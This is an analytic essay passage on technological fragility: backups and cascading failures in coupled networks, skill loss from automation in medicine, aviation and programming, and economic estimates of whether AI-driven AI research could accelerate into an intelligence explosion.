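If parts fail independently, the chance that all of them survive the year is the product of their individual chances of surviving. For a system that needs all of its thousand parts, each with a 99.9% chance of surviving, that product is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The system therefore has about a 63% chance of failing within the year.

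Backups can greatly reduce this risk. If every part has an independent backup, the chance that both copies of a given part fail in the same year is one in a million, and the system's risk falls to about 0.1%. The last row of the table instead assumes that a tenth of failures affect both copies, perhaps because they contain the same bug.

| Number of necessary parts | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
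| No backups | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Independent backups | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| A tenth of failures strike both copies | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 64% |

Common-cause failures undo most of the benefit of the backups. With a thousand parts, the backups reduce the risk only from 63% to about 10%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third copy with the same weakness would hardly help.

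Manheim thinks technology is especially prone to this problem. In an ecosystem, several different species can often do the same job, so a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers, by contrast, usually back up a machine with a nearly identical one. Programmers even avoid duplicates, as Brooks noted, so one error in a shared routine affects everything that uses it.

He acknowledges that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because their designers planned for parts to fail, but he replies that such planning covers only the faults designers expect. His reply is fair, but the networks' record still shows that more connections need not mean more breakdowns.

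The formula also leaves out repair. A system with a thousand parts would have about one failure a year, and if technicians fixed each one within an hour, the system would be out of service for about an hour a year. Collapse can also become likely over an indefinite future without fragility growing, since a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. Manheim's more interesting claim is that the annual risk rises as technology develops, but he does not estimate how high it is now or how fast it is rising.

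### How two networks can fail together

The formula treats failures as independent, but physicists have modeled how they spread. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, consider a network of power stations and a network of computers. Each station needs one particular computer to control it, and each computer needs one particular station for electricity. A station or computer also has to remain connected to the main body of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

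1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. The failures cut other stations off from the main grid. Those stations stop, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of computers splits the communication network. Computers outside its main body stop, along with the stations they control.
4. The grid now has new gaps, which cut off more stations, and the process repeats until nothing else fails or nothing is left.

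The solution is simplest for networks whose nodes (stations or computers) are linked at random, with an average of k links per node. A very large single network keeps a connected core if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. A coupled pair needs about 2.45/k. With an average of four links per node, the single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes in the initial failure and still keep a connected core, but the pair can lose only about 39%.

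The pair also fails more suddenly. As damage to a single network approaches the threshold, its connected core shrinks gradually to zero. The pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold, and slightly more damage reduces this to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, also describes a gradual transition in isolated networks and an abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

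The next table uses the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues to show the share of nodes still working in a pair of networks with four links per node, starting just above and just below the threshold. Stage 0 is the initial failure. In each later stage one network, starting with the power grid, loses the nodes outside its main body.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
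| 35% fail at first | 65% | 59% | 51% | 48% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 40% fail at first | 60% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 27% | 11% | 0% |

The cascade soon stops after an initial loss of 35%, but after a loss of 40% it slows down without stopping. Between stages 5 and 10, the pair of networks loses only about 1.5 percentage points per stage, so an observer might think the worst was over, but the pair then disintegrates. A single network that lost the same 40% would keep 53% of its nodes working.

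Coupling also reverses a result about hubs, which are nodes with many links. A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures well, because the hubs usually survive and hold it together. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with more uneven connections were more vulnerable.

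### When connections reduce the risk

In the model, connections between the two networks only spread failures. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, also accounted for why engineers connect power grids to computers. When a line overloads, a control center that detects the problem can reduce supply or demand in the right places before other lines fail.

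They simulated the Polish power grid, disabled a random 5% of its nodes and varied the share of nodes with a link to a communication network. Electricity in the simulation followed physical laws, so the failure of one line could overload another hundreds of miles away. They tried three versions of the coupling:

| Version | If a power node fails | If a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
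|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication continues on batteries | Does not arise | Less risk |
| Non-ideal | Its communication node may fail too | The control center may lose sight of part of the grid | Less risk |
| Vulnerable | Its communication node may fail too | Its power node stops at once | More risk |

In the first two versions, the grid was safest with a communication link at every node. When Korkali and colleagues ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same grid, it was safest with no coupling. In the non-ideal version, coupling also reduced the risk in four other network layouts. Only the vulnerable version matched the earlier model, and Korkali and colleagues consider it unrealistic because engineers try to keep a failure in one network from disabling the other.

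The Polish grid also shows that the threshold for random networks can fit a real system poorly. The grid has 2,886 links among 2,383 nodes, so the average node has about 2.42 links. A coupled pair of random networks needs an average above about 2.45, so a pair this sparse would collapse even without an initial failure. Real grids are not random, and they work. The general lesson about cascades may still hold, but the 2.45 threshold is not a reliable way to judge how close a country is to a blackout.

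Even without a communication network, the grid in the physical simulation was much more vulnerable than in a simple model where failures pass only between neighbors. The good results for coupling also depend on control software that gives the right commands. The simulation disabled nodes at random and did not include an attacker or a faulty update that sent the same wrong command everywhere. Korkali and colleagues mention that automation could let a cyberattack reach more critical components, and such an attack would use the same connections that contain ordinary failures.

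*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) presents another model, in which a moderate number of connections between power grids may be best. Links let a neighbor absorb a grid's excess load, which prevents some of the largest cascades in each grid. With too many links, neighbors pass on their own overloads, and the links themselves add to the total load. The best number for one grid may also be bad for the whole system, because the added load makes the largest cascades across all the grids bigger. Korkali and colleagues found no such middle point; their best results came with either no coupling or full coupling.

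On balance, the effect of a connection during a failure matters more than the number of connections. Warnings sent between systems can stop a cascade, but a failure can spread when one system cannot work without another. Batteries help by keeping the dependent system running for several hours while people fix the problem.

Both network simulations end when the failures stop, so they do not show how long recovery would take. If power stations need communication to restart and the communication network needs power, even undamaged equipment could stay idle. Grid operators prepare for this by keeping some generators that can start without outside electricity. The Internet may be harder to restart. *On Digital Ubiquity*, a 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, reports that some computer scientists have begun to ask whether anyone could restart it after a total shutdown, and what information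 would be needed where. The author answers that "it really isn't entirely clear."

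## The argument from lost skills and discarded backups

When a network fails, people can limit the damage by doing its work another way until it is restored. A shop whose tills have stopped can still sell bread if the staff can add up a bill and the customers have cash. Several writers argue that successful automation gradually removes this protection. People stop practicing the old method, new workers never learn it, and owners get rid of the equipment. Each failure then does more harm, even if failures are no more frequent than before.

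The argument applies most strongly to machines that almost never fail, because people have little reason to practice doing without them. It does not depend on software being bad or systems being tightly connected.

### Machines that people stop understanding

The novelist Forster (1909) gave the first full picture of such a society in *The Machine Stops*. Almost everyone in the story lives alone in an underground cell, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. People forget that humans built it and begin to worship it. The authorities abolish the respirators that once let people visit the surface, and they kill babies who seem likely to grow up strong. Engineers learn more and more about their own parts of the Machine, until nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs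 the Machine needs repair itself. The Machine stops and the people in the cells die, but some exiles who had learned to live on the surface survive.

Forster made the disaster easier to bring about by having his society depend on one machine for everything, whereas real societies depend on many machines that rarely all stop at once.

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how industrial plant operators lose their skills. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly, with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls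 for more skill than usual.

Operators also forget how the plant works, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Nor can operators simply watch more carefully, because even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

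Bainbridge also worried that the former manual operators supervising the first automated plants were drawing on skills their successors would never acquire. She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to cover general strategies as well. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

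The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted less talk about the singularity and more about dependence, compared the singularity to an urban legend in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He feared that people would hand control to machines that cannot think, one sensible step at a time. It makes sense to use a calculator for long sums and satellite navigation to find the way. It may soon make sense for a doctor to accept a diagnosis from a program more reliable than any human diagnostician.

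Dennett's examples explain why people rarely object, but they do not show that the steps add up to a disaster. If the program is more reliable than doctors, patients benefit when doctors defer to it. Harm comes when the program fails or when people trust it with something it cannot do, and how bad the harm is depends on whether doctors can still manage without it.

The video game designer Jonathan Blow applied a similar argument to programmers in a 2019 talk. According to a summary by the blogger Najera, Blow argued that civilizations lose technologies when they fail to pass on the knowledge behind them. Software keeps getting more complicated, which makes it harder to teach, and most programmers now work many layers of software above the hardware. Blow also claimed that programmers' productivity keeps dropping. The summary gives no figures for this, and Kurzweil estimated that productivity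 was rising.

The claim about teaching is more convincing. Modern programmers leave far more written records than ancient craftsmen did, but Bainbridge thought that people who learn about a process only in a classroom understand and remember little of it. A manual is therefore a poor substitute for colleagues who have done the work.

### Why firms discard what still works

In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, the computer security expert Dan Geer proposed keeping non-digital alternatives in working order. He argued that dependence is the source of risk, so total risk rises with total dependence. People can depend on a system without using it. A shop that sells nothing online still depends on the Internet if its bank does.

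Geer wanted backups that work differently from the machines they back up, because an attacker who can break one copy of a machine can break them all. Programs usually share weaknesses, but old manual methods rarely do. Like Manheim, he also thought that making failures rarer could make the next one worse.

The first step in Geer's argument is too simple, because risk also depends on how reliable the new system is. People who gave up their wells for piped water came to depend on pumps and treatment works, but they also stopped catching cholera from the wells. His argument works better as a reason to keep a backup than as a reason to avoid the new system.

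A firm that keeps a backup method pays for it every year and benefits only if the main one fails, which may never happen. Competitors that drop the backup can charge less. Geer added that the Internet has made very large organizations cheaper to coordinate, so markets consolidate around a few suppliers and the most efficient method replaces the others. Antitrust law may prevent one company from controlling a market, but no similar rule keeps a whole market from depending on one technology.

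He thought people should act soon because the existing alternatives are already paid for, and society could afford to keep them but not to rebuild them after they had decayed. He probably understated the cost of keeping them, since he also wanted people to use them continuously, which requires paid staff.

Few laws protect such alternatives. Geer praised a 2017 Senate bill promoting analog, disconnected ways to operate the most critical infrastructure. Congress passed a version in 2019, but it only set up a pilot program to study the idea. Geer also cited Massachusetts, which he believed was the only state that required shops to accept cash. That law keeps cash in use, but it does not ensure that a shop can open its till during a blackout. The US Naval Academy went further in 2015 and resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite positioning.

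### Do experts lose their skills?

Researchers have begun to measure whether doctors who use AI become worse at working without it, as Dennett's example suggests they might. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It was active only on certain dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

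In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice.

The fall is large enough to take seriously, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct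 evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani also warned against attributing the fall to AI alone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

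| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after the AI was gone, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

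The Polish row also calls for caution because, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before the clinics introduced it, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less attentive in all their examinations, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, doctors would perform worst at the start of an outage and recover as they worked without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the Polish doctors had become less motivated and less focused, and motivation and focus may return faster than forgotten knowledge.

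Pilots seem to keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In 2014 a team led by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner published a test of sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade, so the results only partly support her.

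Geer quotes the journalist William Langewiesche, who investigated the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. Langewiesche described a spiral in which poor human performance leads to more automation, which makes human performance worse. The crash shows that losing flying skills can be fatal, but flying as a whole became much safer while cockpits were automated. As a remedy, *Aviation Week* proposed in 2013 that crews be required to fly a minimum number of takeoffs and landings by hand every six months.

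### Do beginners learn them at all?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn the skill. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions.

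Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need most if the AI failed or made a mistake.

The average hides large differences between ways of using the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average score |
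|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Let it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

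The experiment covers about an hour of work with one library, so it cannot show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss from AI agents, which can complete a task without the user having to think of questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares students' scores on assignments where they could use AI with their scores on supervised exams without it. The students did much better on the assignments, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain little of the gap.

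In the first pilot study for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did. The participants were paid online workers with an incentive to finish quickly, and many employees are in a similar position. An employer who wants staff to practice the old method may have to take the new one away for a while.

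Such practice can mean that doctors find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in ordinary clinics, working without AI on one day in ten would lower a doctor's overall share by about 0.8 percentage points. More recent studies of routine care have found smaller benefits from AI or none, which would make this loss smaller.

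### Which skills must a society keep?

Even a large loss of individual skill need not threaten a society. People have abandoned most of their ancestors' skills, usually without harm. Most people can't shoe a horse and don't need to. Few can use a slide rule, but the calculators that replaced it work independently of one another, so they are very unlikely to all fail at once.

Some losses turned out to be dangerous. By about 1800, the British navy had largely defeated scurvy with lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to limes that contained much less vitamin C. Steamships had by then made most voyages too short for the disease to appear, which hid the continuing need for the old knowledge. Polar expeditions later suffered outbreaks that their doctors could not explain.

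Geer's historical example is the potato, which helped Ireland's population double in sixty years. When the famine began in 1845, most of the Irish lived on potatoes and milk. Blight destroyed the crop across the country, and about a million people died. The famine is strong evidence that dependence without a backup can kill huge numbers of people. But Ireland kept its government, towns and foreign trade, so the famine was not a collapse in Tainter's sense.

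A society most needs to keep a skill if people would suffer serious harm before they could relearn it. The number who still have the skill matters because they can teach others, and if nobody has it, this teaching cannot begin. Suppose a country needs 10,000 people who can run waterworks by hand, and each person who knows how can train five others in a month. If 50 people still know how, there will be 300 after one month, 1,800 after two and 10,800 after three. That would be fast enough for a skill people could do without for several months, but not for running waterworks, because people need water within days.

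The equipment for manual operation has to survive as well. A trained operator cannot open a valve by hand if the manufacturer no longer fits it with a handwheel.

By this test, finding adenomas is not a critical skill, since they usually take years to become cancerous and most examinations could wait out an outage. Airlines can likewise ground their planes during an outage. The results for programmers are more worrying, because other people depend on them to repair failed systems. Recovery may stall if the people who restart a power grid or rebuild a damaged network can't work without tools that the failure has disabled. A small group who practice regularly could prevent this, and maintaining such a group is much easier than keeping everyone in practice.

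### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained in the usual way. Those who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between the individuals could easily explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors gained no measurable lasting benefit from AI, though it didn't seem to harm them either.

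Much probably depends on whether the learner still has to think. A program that points out a growth after the trainee has searched for it gives feedback, but pointing it out first may remove the reason to search. The programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant for explanations did well on the quiz, even though the same assistant would have written the whole program for them.

AI could also slow the loss of knowledge that worried Blow. It can explain old code or a discontinued machine to someone who never met the original engineers. However, an AI that runs in a data center is no use when the network is down. A copy on a laptop would still work for as long as people could charge the battery.

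## Does AI research speed itself up?

For a runaway singularity to happen, AI's help with AI research must grow faster than the research gets harder. AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments, so some feedback exists. Economists have begun to estimate how strong it is, and much of the argument concerns a single number, r.

### What r measures

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in capability when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose a laboratory has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software and then puts in another 1,000. If the software becomes four times as good, r is 2, and if it becomes 1.41 times as good, r is 0.5. "Good" usually means efficient, so software is twice as good if it reaches the same performance with half the computation.

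A high r is not enough for a runaway while a fixed staff of people does the research. The staff adds the same amount of effort every year, so each doubling of total effort takes longer than the last. If AI does the research, better software also increases the amount of research done each year.

The link to the growth equation takes three steps. Let A be the quality of the software and C the cumulative effort.

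1. By the definition of r, A grows in proportion to C^r.
2. One more unit of effort therefore improves the software by an amount proportional to C^(r − 1), which is the same as A^(1 − 1/r).
3. If AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to A. Multiplying the two gives dA/dt = k × A^(2 − 1/r).

The exponent p in the growth equation is therefore 2 − 1/r, so growth is faster than exponential only if r exceeds 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

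| r | p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 16 months | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 7 months | 4 days | 2.5 years |

Crossing the threshold is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes about six years instead of ten, and the difference would be hard to notice in the first two. The acceleration would be weaker if many AI researchers working at once interfered with one another's work, though this would not change the threshold.

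### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates are close to 1, with wide margins. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three times as long as the first. They guess that full automation of AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

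The two estimates are not independent, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI. Besiroglu's group found r above 1 in some fields, such as computer vision, and below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. It isn't obvious which figure deserves more weight, because Stockfish has unusually good records but is a narrow product, while AI research as a whole is a broad field with poor records.

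*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r another way, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The paper treats effort as tripling every year, since staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. It also treats algorithmic efficiency as tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1. But it lists several other estimates of efficiency growth, and each gives a different r if effort triples.

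| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, older estimate | 3-fold | 1 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

So the same method gives anything from a quick fizzle to a strong explosion, depending on whose figure for algorithms you use. The method also works only if progress has been growing at a steady rate, which would stop being true in an explosion.

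The gap between the first two rows also matters because, if new algorithms help mainly at large scale, better software would bring smaller gains once companies stopped making training runs larger. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then depend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers look for algorithms that suit large models because companies keep building them. If chips ran short, researchers might find algorithms that suit smaller models.

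### Harder ideas

Critics of the singularity often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity had fallen in almost every field they examined. By 2014, keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every thirteen years.

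Their findings are weaker evidence against an explosion than critics tend to assume. Chip density doubled roughly 21 times in the period, while the research effort doubled about four times. Ideas were getting harder to find, but each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings of density, so r for chips was about 5. For the whole US economy, the same calculation gives an r of about a third. Research productivity can therefore fall whether r is above or below the threshold. The fall does rule out the naive version of Good's argument, in which difficulty doesn't rise at all.

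Chip density did not grow explosively, despite the high r, because people had to supply the eighteenfold increase in research effort, and they did so slowly. In AI research, the AI would supply the additional effort itself.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a less quantitative case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next advance. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would slow the study of the brain in particular. Kurzweil replied that the brain is full of repeated patterns, so someone copying it would not need to understand each connection. AI developers have since avoided the brake by training networks whose workings they don't understand. The brake slows AI only where progress requires understanding,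 and making these networks reliable may yet require it.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that requires correspondingly strong evidence, and that Good, Chalmers and others have not provided it. His objections include the difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits on hardware, and cases in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Chess ratings are a standard example of such gains.

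The last of these is weaker than it looks, because of the problem of scale that Hutter raised. A fixed number of rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds by a fixed factor, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The estimates of r are too uncertain to support a confident prediction of runaway growth, but too high to justify dismissing it.

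### Is computing power a bottleneck?

All the calculations so far assume that AI systems can do research without more chips. But researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the chips that once served a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper, staff and computing can probably replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use 2% more computing per employee.

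If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion would require only that r be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could cause one, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

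They ran the analysis twice and got opposite answers.

| What researchers need | Elasticity | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in general | 2.58 | 0.34 | Thinking can replace computing |
| Experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Thinking is useless without experiments |

The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

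The results differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, but the best models grew even faster. If the price of a calculation halves while a leading model comes to need ten times as many, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The same spending therefore looks like a switch to something cheaper in the first analysis, which uses the price of a calculation, and like continued buying of something increasingly expensive in the second, which uses the price of a full-size experiment.

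Neither result is strong. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the second analysis could hardly have detected a company substituting between experiments and staff. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The error would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both results if the ratio changed over the decade.

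Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing, a laboratory can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of that quality. If they have to test each new discovery on the latest and largest system, the gain disappears, because the laboratory will use the better algorithms to build a stronger model and will then have to run its experiments on models of that strength.

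Small experiments are a more promising way around the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the resources of one full-size test. Human researchers already do this, so the historical record reflects it and it doesn't by itself change the forecast. AI systems that did it better than people would weaken the bottleneck, but nobody has yet shown how much better they could be.

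Time is a separate constraint, since training a leading model takes months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement speeds up research, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of progress. Because of this delay, a feedback loop strong enough to run away could still look slow for its first year or two.

### Weak links

Computing is one of many possible bottlenecks. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) compares production to a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. Machines may do some tasks almost for free, but the others then take up nearly all the time and money.

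Anthropic found that human review became the constraint once its model Claude was producing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time and review takes the other half, making the writing instantaneous only doubles the speed.

How low a ceiling do weak links impose? *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited computing, total research capacity can't exceed

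L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − s))

where L is the capacity of the people alone and s, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. People are assumed to move to the tasks that AI can't do. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of L.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks substitute moderately (s = 0.5) | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tasks hardly substitute (s = 0.1) | 2.2 | 13 | 167 |

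The formula supports both sides. Adding chips can't raise the ceiling, so a partly automated laboratory can't keep accelerating just by running more copies of its AI. But the ceiling is high once people do only a small part of the work, and it rises steeply as AI learns the remaining tasks. A hundredfold increase in research capacity would be an enormous change even if growth stopped there. Jones's argument is therefore a stronger case that an explosion requires nearly complete automation than that one will never happen.

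Weak links can also exist inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half of the computation at first, perfecting one halves the total, and then progress stalls. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with rapid gains in whatever AI can easily check, such as the speed of a piece of code, and slower gains in the design of new kinds of models. Some gains are also limited from the start. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

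They also distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve explosively at optimizing code and solving mathematical problems while making ordinary progress elsewhere. Chalmers's argument left the same possibility open. A narrow acceleration might still become broad if the machines discovered, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

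### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to put these pieces together. They work out what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though nobody adds staff or chips. It requires

r × a × b > 1

where b is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability and a is the effect of more capable AI on research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r = 1 and b = 6.5, acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

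The only available comparison is rough. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

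The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they found. However, the fourfold figure is the engineers' own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only the engineers' tasks, while research effort includes the chips used for experiments. Recent effort may also have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

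The 9% figure is also an average over 16 points, so if most of the fourfold gain came with the last few models, the current gain per point could be well above 9%.

Feedback through money would add to this. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, and those make AI better still. This loop is clearly operating, but building chip factories and power stations takes years. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition also slows it, with at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026.

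### What the companies report

Most of the evidence for strong feedback comes from companies that sell AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

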